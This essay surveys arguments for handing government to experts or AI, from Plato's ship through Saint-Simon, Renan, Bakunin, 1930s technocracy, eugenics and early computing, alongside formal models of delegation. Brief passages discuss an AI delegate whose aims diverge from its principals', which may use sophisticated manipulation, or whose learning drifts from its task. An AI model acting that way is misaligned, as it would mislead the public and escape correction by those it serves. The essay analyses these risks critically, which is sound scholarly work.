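# Technocracy and the case for handing government to experts or to AI

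## The argument for handing over government and what it has to show

Technocracy is rule by people or systems chosen for their technical or scientific knowledge rather than by election. Two related systems are epistocracy, which gives more power to those who know more, for example by weighting votes, and algocracy, in which algorithms make or tightly constrain public decisions. Much of the case for such systems rests on the argument that humans govern badly and will continue to, that science has produced or will produce a better decision-maker, and that public decisions should therefore pass to that decision-maker or wait for it. Plato wanted philosophers to make the decisions. Later writers proposed engineers, planning computers, independent agencies such as central banks, and improved human beings. In the public dispute of autumn 2026, the candidate is an AI system.

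The philosopher Lechterman reports in *The Perfect Politician* that 51 per cent of Europeans in a 2021 survey supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was over 75 per cent in China, but 40 per cent in the United States and 31 per cent in Britain. Respondents may have been expressing disgust with politicians more than confidence in AI, and the argument for handing over government depends on both.

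### Three premises and two conclusions

The argument for handing over government has three premises, and its conclusion does not follow without all of them. The unreliability premise is that existing human institutions decide badly and that nobody can reform them enough. The superiority premise is that some other decision-maker does, or will, decide better. The authority premise is that whoever decides better ought to decide.

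Philosophers usually discuss a closely related argument, which *Estlund on Epistocracy* (Lippert-Rasmussen 2012) sets out in steps: political questions have true answers; only a small elite knows them; if such answers exist, those who know them should rule; so the elite should rule. Some critics deny that there are true answers, others hold that ordinary citizens know them as well as any elite, and Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, denies that authority follows from expertise. An argument from unreliability requires less knowledge, because the better decision-maker only has to come closer to the truth, but it still needs a standard for measuring how close each decision-maker comes.

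Most of the argument's persuasive force comes from the unreliability premise. Lechterman explains the appeal of an automated politician by noting that human politicians suffer from fatigue, ignorance, self-deception and dishonesty, while a machine does not tire and is hard to bribe. But the premise alone doesn't justify a handover, because the replacement is fallible too. A handover is worthwhile only if it reduces the average loss by more than the transition adds, including the mistakes a new decision-maker makes while learning the work. A long catalogue of government failures shows that the average loss is high under present institutions, but not how large it would be under the replacement or how much the transition would add.

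The comparison also has to cover every part of the job. A chatbot standing for parliament might answer constituents' questions and cast votes tolerably well. But Lechterman points out that elected office includes negotiating compromises, managing staff and sitting on committees, and doubts that a chatbot could do these things without human supervision.

The argument also depends on the words "cannot reform them enough", which rule out improving the existing institutions instead. C would probably be much lower for that alternative. Evidence that a parliament performs badly does not show that it would keep doing so under different rules.

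The case for handing over government supports delegating now if a better decision-maker already exists, but if one is only expected, it supports waiting and postponing large or irreversible decisions until it arrives. Lechterman gives a conditional version of the case for an AI ruler, arguing that anyone who values democracy only for its results must accept that handing decisions to AI systems becomes a moral obligation if those systems overcome their biases and their vulnerability to manipulation. Listing the defects of present systems cannot refute this conditional, but the conditional also gives no reason to hand over anything today. Waiting is not neutral either, because the institutions that proponents condemn continue to govern in the meantime.

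### From advice to rule

Epistemic delegation means accepting another's judgement of what is true or best in place of one's own, as a finance minister does when she believes the central bank's inflation forecast. Political delegation means giving another the power to make decisions that bind people. A parliament does this when it lets the central bank set interest rates, which bind borrowers even if they don't believe the bank's forecast.

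A government can move from taking advice to handing over decisions in four steps. First, it consults an expert or an AI and weighs the advice against other considerations. Second, it defers, routinely adopting the advice while remaining free to reject it. Third, it lets the expert or AI make decisions that take effect unless someone vetoes them. Fourth, it lets the expert or AI decide without a veto.

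Governments can move up these steps without deciding to. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior who oversees too many activities has no time to learn about each, so she rubber-stamps her subordinate's proposals for fear of picking something worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) extends the point to AI systems that support decisions. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even where managers give final approval. A ministry could thus be deferring to its AI system, or holding a veto it never uses, while the law still describes the system as an adviser.

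*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) considers a principal, meaning whoever delegates, and an agent who share the same values. It shows that the principal should be willing to let the agent make any decision if and only if she "totally trusts" its beliefs. This means that whenever she learns that the agent's estimate of some quantity has reached a certain level, her own estimate rises to that level or higher, if it was not there already, whatever the quantity and the level. If their values differ, she may totally trust the agent's beliefs and still have reason not to hand over decisions.

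When their values differ, a principal may believe everything an adviser tells her and still have good reason not to let the adviser choose. The gap between what a delegate aims at and what those who delegated want is called the delegate's bias. When the delegate is a government agency, political scientists call the result of this bias bureaucratic drift, the term used in *Delegation* (2013), a textbook chapter on models of a legislature and its agencies.

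### A test of delegation

A simple model shows how biased a delegate can be before the principal does better to decide for herself. Suppose that the right policy is a number, such as the level of defence spending, which varies with circumstances around a known average with standard deviation σ. The loss from a decision is the square of its distance from the right policy, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss. A principal who cannot see the circumstances does best to choose the average. Her expected loss is then the average squared distance from the mean, which is the variance, σ². A delegate who sees the right policy but aims b away from it misses by b every time, so the principal's loss is b². She does better to delegate only if b² is smaller than σ².

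Suppose σ is 3, so the principal's expected loss from deciding in ignorance is 9. If a delegate has a known bias of 2, her loss from delegating is 4, and she should delegate. Now suppose she knows only that the bias b has mean 0 and standard deviation 4. Her expected loss from delegating is the expected value of b², which is the square of the mean bias plus its variance, here 0 + 16 = 16. This is more than 9, so she should keep the decision. Biases in opposite directions average to 0 across many delegates, but she will get only one, and a bias in either direction adds to her loss.

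Economists have worked out richer versions. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared delegating a decision with asking the informed agent for advice. Asking for advice is a stronger alternative than deciding uninformed, because the principal may learn something. He found that she still does better to delegate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. An adviser with different aims has reason to slant the advice, so some information is lost when the principal keeps control. Herrmann and colleagues object that classic models of this type assume the principal knows the agent's bias, which they consider unrealistic for AI systems. If they are right, the second calculation above (16 against 9) is the relevant one.

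Laussel and Long (2019), in *Tying the Politicians' Hands*, apply the same reasoning to elected politicians. In their model, voters know neither the true external threat nor the politician's private taste for defence spending. By the same test, voters should keep the decision if the square of the expected bias plus the variance of the bias exceeds the variance of the threat. The paper also considers an option that the test leaves out, a constitution that sets a cap and a floor and leaves the politician free in between. If the threat can lie anywhere from −2 to 2 and the politician's taste anywhere from −1 to 1, the best limits for the median voter are −1.5 and 1.5. Greater uncertainty about the bias narrows the band, and complete freedom is best only when there is no such uncertainty. So even if a delegate passes the simple test, limited delegation can be better than either an unlimited handover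 or none.

Whether the principal should also keep a veto is less settled. Dessein concludes that a veto typically leaves her worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, disputes this with a model in which delegation has no such advantage. Hu and Lei, in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, study an agent whose preferences do not depend on circumstances. They find that a veto is optimal when the principal is more averse than the agent to the risks of leaving the status quo. A public deciding whether to change its form of government could well be more averse to those risks than the agent.

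The simple test credits the delegate with perfect sight, which no candidate has. Herrmann and colleagues give an example with partial knowledge. A box holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice, who gains 2 on average by opening it, always opens it. Bob can first rule out one value that the box does not hold, but he values every payoff either 4 higher or 3 lower than Alice does, with equal probability. Over the twelve equally likely cases that the paper lists, Bob's choices bring Alice 23/12, or about 1.92. He knows more than she does, and she is still slightly better off deciding alone. (The paper's own summary score shows a much wider gap, mainly because its sum leaves out two of Bob's gains.)

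Their central result is that delegating a particular kind of decision can be rational despite considerable misalignment if the agent is accurate enough, whereas delegating every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment. Nobody can list in advance the wars, epidemics and constitutional quarrels that a government will face, so full handover is close to delegating every possible decision and requires a similar degree of alignment. A delegate's good record at setting interest rates or forecasting floods supports only delegating tasks like those.

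A capable delegate may also face different problems than its principal would, a factor Herrmann and colleagues call reach. An AI system might have better options than any minister, but it might also have worse ones, such as sophisticated manipulation, in which case even an accurate delegate could leave the principal worse off.

### What the test leaves out

The quantities σ and b measure how well a delegate rules, but no value of b determines whether it has legitimacy, the right to rule. A citizen can accept that an unelected body would choose better policies and still deny that it has the right to impose them.

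The power to take the decision back is also missing, and including it can reverse the answer. The earlier delegate, whose bias has mean 0 and standard deviation 4, might have no bias with probability one half and otherwise a bias of about 5.7 in either direction. The average loss from a one-period trial is 16, against 9 for keeping the decision. If the principal then learns the bias and can dismiss a bad delegate without further loss, the average loss in each later period is 4.5. After three periods, the total loss is 25 with the trial and 27 without it. A delegate who fails the one-off test is therefore worth trying when dismissal is easy. Herrmann and colleagues likewise suggest learning by repeated trial, but mainly where stakes are low; it becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

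Reversibility also matters because the argument's two conclusions, delegating now and waiting, seriously conflict only when a handover is hard to undo. Suppose that a delegate with a bias of 2 is available today and that one with no bias will arrive after four periods. Waiting produces a total loss of 36. Delegating now and permanently produces a loss of 4 in every period, which adds up to more than 36 after the ninth. Delegating now and switching when the unbiased delegate arrives produces a total loss of only 16.

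Rulers' agreement with the public and the accuracy of their judgments can both decline over time. Laussel and Long recall Rousseau's warning that even if representatives want what their constituents want when they take power, nothing ensures that the agreement will last. Lucky (2019) argues in *Flawed Wisdom* that rule by experts may degrade the systems of knowledge it depends on.

The test assumes one principal with one aim, but citizens have different aims and would not all choose the same delegate. Suppose σ is 3 and the delegate has a bias of 2 towards higher spending. Replacing the uninformed policy with the delegate's cuts the median citizen's loss from 9 to 4. It raises the loss of a citizen who always wants 2 less than the median from 13 to 16, and cuts the loss of one who always wants 2 more from 13 to zero. *Authority and Expertise* makes a related argument that citizens of a pluralistic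 society normally either have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts or have reason to obey different ones, so no expert gains general authority.

The chosen delegate may not even have a single aim. *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo 2010) models an agency in which a subordinate drafts policy and a boss can overrule the draft but loses something by doing so. When the two rank three policies in opposite orders, the boss lets small departures pass and corrects large ones. The agency can then choose policy s over t and t over r, yet r over s. No single value of b describes such an agency, and a principal may get a worse outcome by appointing people close to her own views than by appointing people further from them.

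Existing institutions would also need competence to choose a delegate, and the unreliability premise is that they lack it. A defender of the handover can reply that picking an expert is easier than being one. Patients, for example, can choose a surgeon by her results. But they rely on her record of comparable operations, and no candidate has a comparable record of governing a whole country in place of its people.

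## Rule by those who know, from Plato to the engineers of the 1930s

### The pilot and the crew

The oldest well-known version of the argument for handing government to experts is a story about a ship in Book VI of Plato's *Republic*. The captain is taller and stronger than anyone in the crew, but he is a little deaf, a little blind and knows little about navigation (*The Complete Plato*). The sailors quarrel over who should steer, although none of them has learned how. When the captain refuses them the helm, they drug him, tie him up and take the ship, and they call anyone who helps them a fine pilot. A real pilot has to study the seasons, the sky, the stars and the winds, but Plato says the mutineers would call him a star-gazer and a good-for-nothing for doing so.

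The captain stands for the people, the sailors for the politicians who manage them, and the pilot for the philosopher. The quarrel on deck illustrates the unreliability premise, and the pilot's training illustrates the superiority premise. Plato states the authority premise outright when he says that the true pilot must steer whether other people like it or not. The crew can't tell a pilot from a babbler because that takes some knowledge of navigation, and a city might never find its best ruler for the same reason.

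But a pilot's skill lies in reaching a port, and the passengers decide which one. Many political disputes are likewise about which goals to pursue. Plato answers that philosophers know what is good as well as how to achieve it, after an education and a period of service that last until they are fifty. If there is no such knowledge of the good, experts have no special claim to choose a society's goals. Plato also denies his rulers private property and families of their own, so that they have little to gain from ruling badly.

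Aristotle, Plato's pupil, replies in the *Politics* that a crowd may judge better than its best member. He compares it to a feast to which many people contribute, which can be better than a dinner that one person pays for. Some people understand one part of a poem or a piece of music and some another, and among them they understand the whole. He does not claim that this works for every crowd, and says that some are no better than animals. The reply depends on people knowing different things, since a crowd that shares one mistake gains nothing from its size. (Mathematicians later worked out when many judges outperform one.)

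Aristotle's other reply is about who can judge the result. He first gives the expert's side, that only physicians can call a physician to account and only geometers can choose a geometer. He then points out that the person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, a guest judges a feast better than the cook, and a pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter. So even the pilot, Plato's expert, is sometimes a user of other people's work. This reply is strongest where results appear quickly, since a householder notices a leaking roof in the first storm but may live above rotten foundations for years without knowing it.

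Neither reply requires ordinary citizens to run the government themselves. Aristotle recommends the arrangement he credits to Solon, the Athenian lawgiver, in which they elect officials and call them to account but do not hold high office individually. He also argues on practical grounds that a state that shuts many poor people out of office fills itself with enemies.

### Scientists in place of priests

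Plato described a kind of philosopher that no city had yet produced. By 1800 reformers could point to the physicists who had followed Newton as real people with a successful body of knowledge. In 1803 the French nobleman Saint-Simon invited the public, in *Letters from an Inhabitant of Geneva to His Contemporaries*, to open a subscription in Newton's honour. Each subscriber would name three people from each of seven fields: mathematics, physics, chemistry, physiology, literature, painting and music. The 21 people with the most nominations would share the money and form a council. Saint-Simon wanted subscribers to vote again every year and be free to name the same people.

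Saint-Simon thought all classes would be happy if scientists held spiritual power (authority over what people believe and teach), property owners held temporal power (control of law, taxes and force), and everyone could nominate the leaders. Merz (1906), a historian of nineteenth-century thought, describes the first part of this plan as a transfer of spiritual power from priests to men of science. He adds that Saint-Simon considered gravitation the ultimate law of the universal order, which helps explain why a mathematician might seem qualified to guide a society.

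Saint-Simon therefore mainly wanted epistemic delegation, with political delegation going to the owners. The best feature of this arrangement is that the annual vote makes it easy to reverse. But the vote also brings back the problem of Plato's crew, because subscribers who know no physics would have to choose the physicists.

Auguste Comte, who was Saint-Simon's secretary as a young man, made a stronger argument. He wrote in 1822 that nobody demands freedom of conscience in astronomy or chemistry, because everyone finds it reasonable to trust what competent people have established. People demand it in politics, he argued, only because politics has not yet become a science, and once it does, they will defer to experts there too. Comte later designed a "Religion of Humanity" with a priesthood of scientifically trained philosophers. They would educate, advise and censure but own no wealth and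 command no troops, while bankers and industrialists governed.

The comparison with astronomy is weaker than it looks. People trust astronomers largely because anyone can watch an eclipse arrive on time, and a science of society would need the same record before it deserved the same trust. Even then, predicting a policy's effects would not settle whether a country should want the policy. Two people can accept the same forecast of a tax's effects on wages and rents and still vote differently.

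### Renan's armed sages and manufactured gods

Comte expected people to defer willingly to a science they trusted. The French historian Ernest Renan considered what might happen if their consent were not needed. He wrote his *Philosophical Dialogues* at Versailles in May 1871, while the Paris Commune, a revolutionary government, held the capital. He published them in 1876 in *Dialogues et fragments philosophiques*. In the preface, he warns that none of the characters speaks for him and calls the book a conversation between the lobes of his brain. He also reports that a friend advised him not to print it because it chilled the heart.

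The third dialogue is titled "Dreams". Its main speaker, Théoctiste, believes that the universe exists to produce an ever higher consciousness, and he considers whether reason might come to rule through everyone, a few, or a single being.

Théoctiste first dismisses the democratic route, saying that nobody could convert two billion people to reason one at a time, and that nobody needs to. He argues that the theorems of the early nineteenth-century mathematicians Abel and Cauchy are certain even if only a hundred people understand them. In his view, the rest of humanity need not believe in science as long as it serves science and bows to its power. Another speaker, Eudoxe, objects that persuading people would be better than deceiving or subduing them. Théoctiste replies that he and his friends needed forty years of undisturbed thought to reach a few imperfect ideas, and that most people cannot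 live like that.

This leaves rule by a few, and Théoctiste's argument for it depends on weapons. In the Middle Ages horses and armour made the noble master of the peasant, and he says 27 knights destroyed a peasant rising at Meaux in a day. An elite can't fully rely on existing armies because, as Théophraste points out in the second dialogue, they recruit from the people and may come to share the people's wishes. But future weapons, Théoctiste argues, might require so much abstract science that only those who had mastered it could use them. A small group able to destroy the planet would then be sovereign. It could threaten people with a real hell, unlike the medieval church's imaginary one, and anyone who refused to recognise the reign of science would die at once.

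Eudoxe calls this a nightmare and says that such tyrants would find nobody to carry out their orders. Théoctiste answers that they could keep a force of obedient soldiers without moral scruples in some remote part of Asia. He concedes that absolute rule by one part of humanity over another is odious if the rulers are selfish. But he says his aristocracy would be reason incarnate, "a truly infallible papacy", so its power could only do good.

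In the simple test of delegation, he has set the delegate's bias at zero by definition. His only evidence for the rulers' wisdom is their machinery. He says that a theory proves its own truth by producing terrible machines. A working bomb does prove that its owners' physics is right, but not that they want what is good for the people they rule. If they don't, nobody can correct them once revolt has become impossible.

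Eudoxe then objects that the knowledge Théoctiste imagines would exceed the capacity of any human brain. Théoctiste answers that science could make better brains. Physiology and selective breeding might produce a superior race, each member worth ten of us, which he calls *dévas* after the gods of Hindu tradition. Their blood, brain and nerves, as well as their knowledge, would give them a right to govern. Gardeners get double flowers by turning a plant's reproductive organs into petals, and breeders might likewise direct all of a body's nervous energy to the brain at the expense of reproduction. The *dévas* would live in artificial surroundings, and each would cost a calculable sum in apparatus, selection and education. They would use humans as humans use animals. Théoctiste says we should imagine them as incarnations of the good and the true and be glad to serve them.

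Théoctiste's third possibility goes further. The whole universe would live for one all-knowing, all-powerful being, much as France had lived for Louis XIV.

Plato's rulers earn authority by knowing what is good for the city, whereas the *dévas* have it because they are a higher kind of being. Théoctiste openly ties this claim to the inequality of human races, which Renan also asserts in his own voice in the preface. Greater intelligence would not make the *dévas* want what humans want, and the comparison with animals suggests that their aims would differ, since people are more intelligent than cattle but have seldom ruled them well.

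Eudoxe also asks whether the public would notice its future master growing and take precautions. Théoctiste expects that it would, and that it would persecute chemists and physiologists more harshly than the Inquisition did its victims. He suggests that the most dangerous moment in a planet's life may be when the hopes of science become known, and that thousands of humanities on other planets may have perished at that point. He trusts that war and industry will make science too useful to suppress. He does not directly answer Eudoxe's last question on the subject, which is why a superior humanity should not benefit everyone.

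### Bakunin's academy

The Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin was writing against government by scientists in the same year, 1871. In *God and the State*, he imagines an academy of the most distinguished scientists, moved only by love of truth, which makes no law that conflicts with the latest discoveries, and he still calls its rule a monstrosity.

One of his reasons is that science is always incomplete. Forcing all of life to conform to what science has established so far would cripple people, because life contains much that scientists have not yet studied. A defender of the academy can answer that every government acts on incomplete knowledge and that the academy would at least have more of it. This is a fair reply to the claim that scientists would govern badly, but it does not address the claim that they would govern too much, since rulers who believe they have the correct answer have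 less reason to leave people alone.

Bakunin also argues that citizens who understand why the academy's laws are right don't need the academy, while those who obey without understanding become "a society, not of men, but of brutes", like the Jesuit missions in Paraguay. He doesn't consider the middle case of a patient who, without understanding surgery, chooses a surgeon by her results. This works only if someone outside the profession can see those results, which was Aristotle's point about the guest and the cook.

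Bakunin's most powerful objection is that office would corrupt the scientists. He says that even the greatest genius grows sluggish on becoming an academician, and that a scientific body in power would soon give up science and work to stay in power by making society "ever more stupid and consequently more in need of its government". Suppose that a principal who decides for herself has an expected loss of 9, and that over many years in office her delegate's bias grows to 5, for a loss of 25. She should take the decision back. But if the delegate has meanwhile kept her so ignorant that her expected loss from deciding for herself is now 36, then by the simple test she should keep him. She has a stronger reason to keep delegating than when she started, even though she is much worse off.

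Bakunin offers little evidence beyond the reputation of academies, but he calls the corruption of the privileged a law without exceptions. He says the law also applies to elected parliaments, which he thinks turn into a political aristocracy within a few years, and he cites the United States and Switzerland as examples. His argument therefore gives no reason to prefer politicians to scientists, since he rejects both, along with all legislation.

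Bakunin accepts advice from experts but not their right to command. He consults the bootmaker about boots and the engineer about railways, compares several opinions, and chooses the one that seems soundest. This suits decisions that each person can make alone. But a town that needs one sewer cannot let every resident follow a different engineer, so somebody has to make a choice that binds the rest.

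In *Textes sur la science et les savants*, Bakunin insists that a government of men of science would be impotent and oppressive, even if they called themselves positivists and disciples of Comte. La Presse Anarchiste's *Bakounine et la science* (2007) takes Comte's own career as confirmation, arguing that the positivists began sincerely but soon invented a new cult with its own priests and hierarchy. This account is hostile, and Comte's priests never held power, so their story illustrates vanity in a movement better than corruption in a government.

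### Engineers and energy certificates

In the United States after the First World War, critics of business proposed rule by engineers. The economist Thorstein Veblen argued in *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921) that owners routinely keep production below what their factories could make, because scarcity raises profits. A mill that sells 100 coats at $10 takes in $1,000. If it sells 70 at $15, it takes in $1,050 and saves cloth and wages, but 30 people go without coats. Veblen thought engineers had no such interest in waste and already knew how to run the plants. *Threats and Opportunities of Technocracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Jańczuk, 2026) summarises his plan as one in which absentee owners would give up their businesses voluntarily and technicians and workers would replace them. But Veblen thought American engineers were nowhere near ready to attempt it.

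The word "technocracy" comes from the same period, and Jańczuk notes that writers often credit it to William Henry Smyth, a Californian engineer. Howard Scott, who presented himself as an engineer and knew Veblen, made it the name of a movement. The movement became a national sensation in the winter of 1932–33, when factories stood idle and around a quarter of American workers were unemployed. Scott's closest collaborator was M. King Hubbert, a young geophysicist who later became famous for predicting the peak of American oil production. Hubbert wrote most of the movement's handbook, the *Technocracy Study Course* (1934).

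Scott and Hubbert blamed the Depression on money. They argued that machines had made goods abundant while replacing the workers whose wages were supposed to buy them. They proposed replacing money with energy certificates and pricing everything by the energy used to make it.

In a community of 1,000 adults, for example, engineers would first measure the energy available for the year, say 10 million kilowatt-hours. They set aside 4 million for new machinery, hospitals, schools and other common services, and divide the remaining 6 million equally, so each adult receives certificates for 6,000 kilowatt-hours. They price goods by the energy needed to make them. If making 2,000 pairs of shoes takes 40,000 kilowatt-hours, including the energy spent on leather and transport, each pair costs 20 kilowatt-hours. A woman who buys a pair has 5,980 left, and the factory uses the shop's record of the sale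 to decide what to make next. She cannot lend her certificates or give them away, and any unspent ones expire at the end of the year.

The prices of all the consumer goods add up to the 6 million kilowatt-hours used to make them, and the certificates are worth the same total. People can therefore always afford everything the factories produce. This was attractive in 1932, when goods sat unsold in warehouses while people went hungry.

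The totals match, but supply and demand for each product may not. If people want 2,500 pairs of shoes and the factory has made only 2,000, the price stays at 20, because each pair still takes the same energy to make. Somebody must then ration the shoes or let people queue. Energy is also a poor measure of other scarce things. A violin that takes a master craftsman 300 hours but only 50 kilowatt-hours would cost less than three pairs of shoes, so violins would have a long waiting list.

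The second step, where the engineers set aside 4 million kilowatt-hours, has a larger gap. If they set aside 5 million instead, everyone would have 5,000 to spend this year and probably more in ten years. Old people might reasonably prefer the first plan and young people the second. Measuring energy can't settle which plan is right, or whether the 4 million should go to hospitals or to dams. Equal shares may be good, but they are a moral choice too. The old and the young could agree on every fact and still disagree about the plan, yet one lasting trait of technocratic thinking, which Jańczuk takes from the political scientist Robert Putnam, is the belief that most conflicts come from misinformation and that reasoning can resolve them.

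The *Study Course* left such choices to the engineers. The heads of the industries and services would form a "Continental Control" of about a hundred people, which would choose one of its members as director and could remove him. The public would have no vote. Hubbert and Scott saw this as the ordinary way to run a telephone company, where staff promote people who know the work. But a telephone company has customers who can complain or leave, and owners who have already decided its purpose.

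The movement's national influence collapsed within weeks of its peak. In January 1933 newspapers questioned Scott's engineering credentials, his speech on national radio disappointed listeners, and Columbia University, which had housed his survey of American industry, ended the connection. Several of his colleagues broke with him. Franklin Roosevelt took office in March and began offering relief and jobs, which did not require abolishing money as Scott's plan did. Scott's organisation, Technocracy Inc., had no comparable route to power because it scorned elections and its plan required the owners of American industry to step aside.

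Jańczuk, following the historian Howard Segal, attributes the movement's failure to its alleged anti-Catholicism and its resemblance to fascism in hierarchy, insignia, salute and military bearing. That may explain why the movement did not recover, but it cannot explain the loss of attention in early 1933, because the uniformed parades came later. Local sections survived for decades, mostly in the western states and Canada, but nobody tried energy certificates on a national scale.

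### Breeding better citizens

Eugenics, the attempt to improve a population's hereditary qualities by influencing who has children, was another proposed remedy for bad government. If people govern badly because of their inherited qualities, the state could change the people without changing the form of government. The idea is as old as Plato's *Republic*, in which the rulers secretly rig a lottery so that the best guardians have the most children.

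Germany carried out the largest programme. A law of July 1933 provided for compulsory sterilisation on grounds that included schizophrenia, epilepsy, hereditary blindness and "congenital feeble-mindedness". Special courts decided each case, and two of the three members were doctors. The state had delegated political power directly to experts, since the medical majority could order an operation against the patient's will. In 1934, their first year, the courts approved about 56,000 applications and rejected fewer than 4,000. By 1945 doctors had sterilised about 400,000 people, and several thousand had died from the operation. From 1939 the state also used doctors to select psychiatric patients for killing, and by August 1941 it had murdered more than 70,000 in gas chambers.

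A dictatorship ran this programme and chose the experts, so it is weak evidence about experts working under a free press and independent courts. But democracies including Sweden and the United States also sterilised people by law, on a smaller scale, and the US Supreme Court upheld the practice in 1927.

The sterilisation programmes could not have done much to reduce hereditary disorders. Many of these disorders appear only in people who inherit the gene responsible from both parents. Suppose that 1 copy in 100 of a gene is the harmful version. Then 1 person in 10,000 has the disorder, while about 200 in 10,000 carry a single harmful copy and are healthy. If the state sterilises everyone who has the disorder before they have children, the frequency of the harmful version falls from q to q/(1 + nq) after n generations. Starting from 0.01, it takes 100 generations, or about 2,500 years, to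 halve. The British geneticist R. C. Punnett published calculations of this kind in 1917, well before Germany passed its sterilisation law in 1933. Sterilisation can work faster where a single copy causes the disorder, but the symptoms of one such disorder, Huntington's disease, usually begin after people have had their children.

Some of the strongest critics of these laws were geneticists who wanted a different kind of eugenics. Hermann Muller, an American who had shown that X-rays cause mutations, published *Out of the Night* in 1935 while working in the Soviet Union. He argued that nobody can compare people's genes while some grow up in poverty and others in comfort, so economic equality had to come first. Women could then choose artificial insemination with sperm from outstanding men. He thought that within a century or two most people could have the innate quality of men such as Lenin,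 Newton, Beethoven and Marx.

The standard formula for selective breeding suggests a slower start. Children's average gain is the parents' average advantage multiplied by heritability, the share of a trait's variation that comes from genetic effects parents pass on to their children. If a trait averages 100 in the population, 140 among donors and 100 among mothers, the parents' average advantage is 20 points. With a heritability of one half, the children will average 110. Repeating the process would raise the average further, but each round takes a generation, and no scale exists for measuring fitness for self-government. In 1936 Muller sent his book to Stalin and proposed the scheme as Soviet policy. Stalin did not adopt it, and Muller left the Soviet Union the next year.

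In 1939 Muller drafted a statement for an international genetics congress in Edinburgh, which more than twenty scientists eventually signed. It became known as the geneticists' manifesto. The manifesto said that equal living conditions and an end to race prejudice had to come before any genetic improvement. It also called for access to birth control and for selection to be voluntary. The signatories' aims were health, intelligence, and the qualities of temperament that favour fellow-feeling over personal success. This last aim returned seventy years later as a proposal for biomedical moral enhancement, the use of drugs or genetic changes to make people behave better.

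Unlike Renan's Théoctiste, the signatories wanted no ruling caste. They expected everyone to benefit, which answers Eudoxe's question. But someone would still have to decide which qualities count as outstanding and keep to that decision for generations. Muller changed his own choices in less than thirty years. When he took up the plan again in the United States after the Second World War, he had dropped Lenin and Marx from his list of model fathers and added Lincoln and Einstein.

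## Computers as instruments of government, 1945 to 1973

### Dubarle's governing machine

After the Second World War, the electronic computer seemed to offer a quicker way to improve on the human brain than selective breeding, which would have taken generations to produce better rulers. In *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, Dominique Dubarle, a French Dominican friar trained in mathematical logic, reported that the new American machines could work out the path of a shell in thirty seconds, less time than the shell took to land, while a skilled person needed at least two days. He was reviewing *Cybernetics*, in which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener set out a science of control and communication in animals and machines. In his headline, Dubarle looked ahead to a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing.

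In the article, which Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints in full, Dubarle imagines a machine that collects figures on production and markets, predicts how people will probably react to each possible measure, and picks the best one. He thinks it might make up for the obvious shortcomings of politicians. He also thinks it could cope with uncertainty, because the devices that aimed anti-aircraft guns already predicted where a pilot under fire would probably fly. He treats government as a game in the mathematical sense, in which each player's result depends on what the others do, and machines could already be designed to play chess. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every field. Without violence, it could leave everyone else to choose between ruin and cooperating with its plan.

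But people's behaviour, unlike the rules of chess, changes in response to results and forecasts. If a government predicts a sugar shortage, shoppers may stock up and cause one. Dubarle mentions the American election of the previous month, which Truman won after Gallup's polls had predicted his defeat. He thinks such a game can be stable enough to calculate only if most players either don't know what is happening and are exploited by skilled players, or willingly leave the decisions to a privileged few. If he is right, the public would have to give up much of its power before anyone could tell whether the machine should have any.

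In *La machine à gouverner*, Triclot (2010) points out that hardly any real computers existed when Dubarle wrote. By 1950 Dubarle himself was saying that the resources for scientifically effective government had barely begun to exist.

Wiener quoted the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* and replied that the machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He feared instead that a person or group would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else, or that leaders would govern by methods as narrow and indifferent as if a machine had devised them. He thought officials on both sides of the Cold War were already governing this way. On this view, bias in government by machine would come mostly from the people who run the machine, and a citizen who inspected only the machine would miss it.

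Wiener also thought that Americans had plenty of "know-how" but little "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be. He retells the story of the monkey's paw, in which a father wishes for a hundred pounds and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. A machine told only to raise output might likewise do so by causing harm that nobody would have accepted. A machine that learns would not necessarily stick to its task either. Wiener notes that a learning chess machine may change without notice into one that does something else entirely if its designer does not build in the rules as fixed constraints.

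### Dispersed knowledge and Lange's computer

Wiener worried about who would control the machine. The economist Friedrich Hayek had already given a reason to doubt that anyone could supply it with the facts it needed. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) grants that planning an economy would be a problem of pure logic if one mind knew everyone's wants and all the available resources and techniques. But no mind ever has this knowledge, because it exists only as scattered and often contradictory pieces held by millions of people.

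Hayek accepts that a panel of experts may have the best scientific knowledge, although somebody still has to choose the right experts. But much useful knowledge is not scientific. A shipper knows which steamer will leave half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is idle. Hayek argues that statistics cannot convey this knowledge because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in quality and location, and those differences may be what matters for a particular decision. People also rely on habits and rules whose reasons they cannot explain, so they could not tell a planner everything they know.

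Prices let people use this knowledge without collecting it in one place. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less tin without knowing why it has become scarce.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange had been arguing with Hayek about planning since the 1930s. Hayek and his colleague Lionel Robbins had said that no planning board could solve the thousands of simultaneous equations that determine the right prices. Lange replied that it didn't have to, because the board could announce prices, raise them where goods ran short, and lower them where goods piled up. In a 1967 essay, Lange wrote that his answer would now be simpler. "So what's the trouble?" he asked, since a computer could solve the equations in less than a second.

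Suppose that at a price of p, factories would buy 100 − 2p tonnes of tin and mines would supply 10 + p. At a price of 20, the factories would buy 60 tonnes but the mines would supply only 30, so the board raises the price and keeps adjusting it until it reaches 30, where both quantities are 40. A computer that has both formulas finds this price at once. Unlike the fixed prices of the 1930s energy certificates, this price responds to scarcity. Lange adds that the market is a slow computing device, prone to booms and slumps, and that its price changes cause people gains and losses. He concedes that some problems may be too large for any computer, and he would leave consumer goods to the market.

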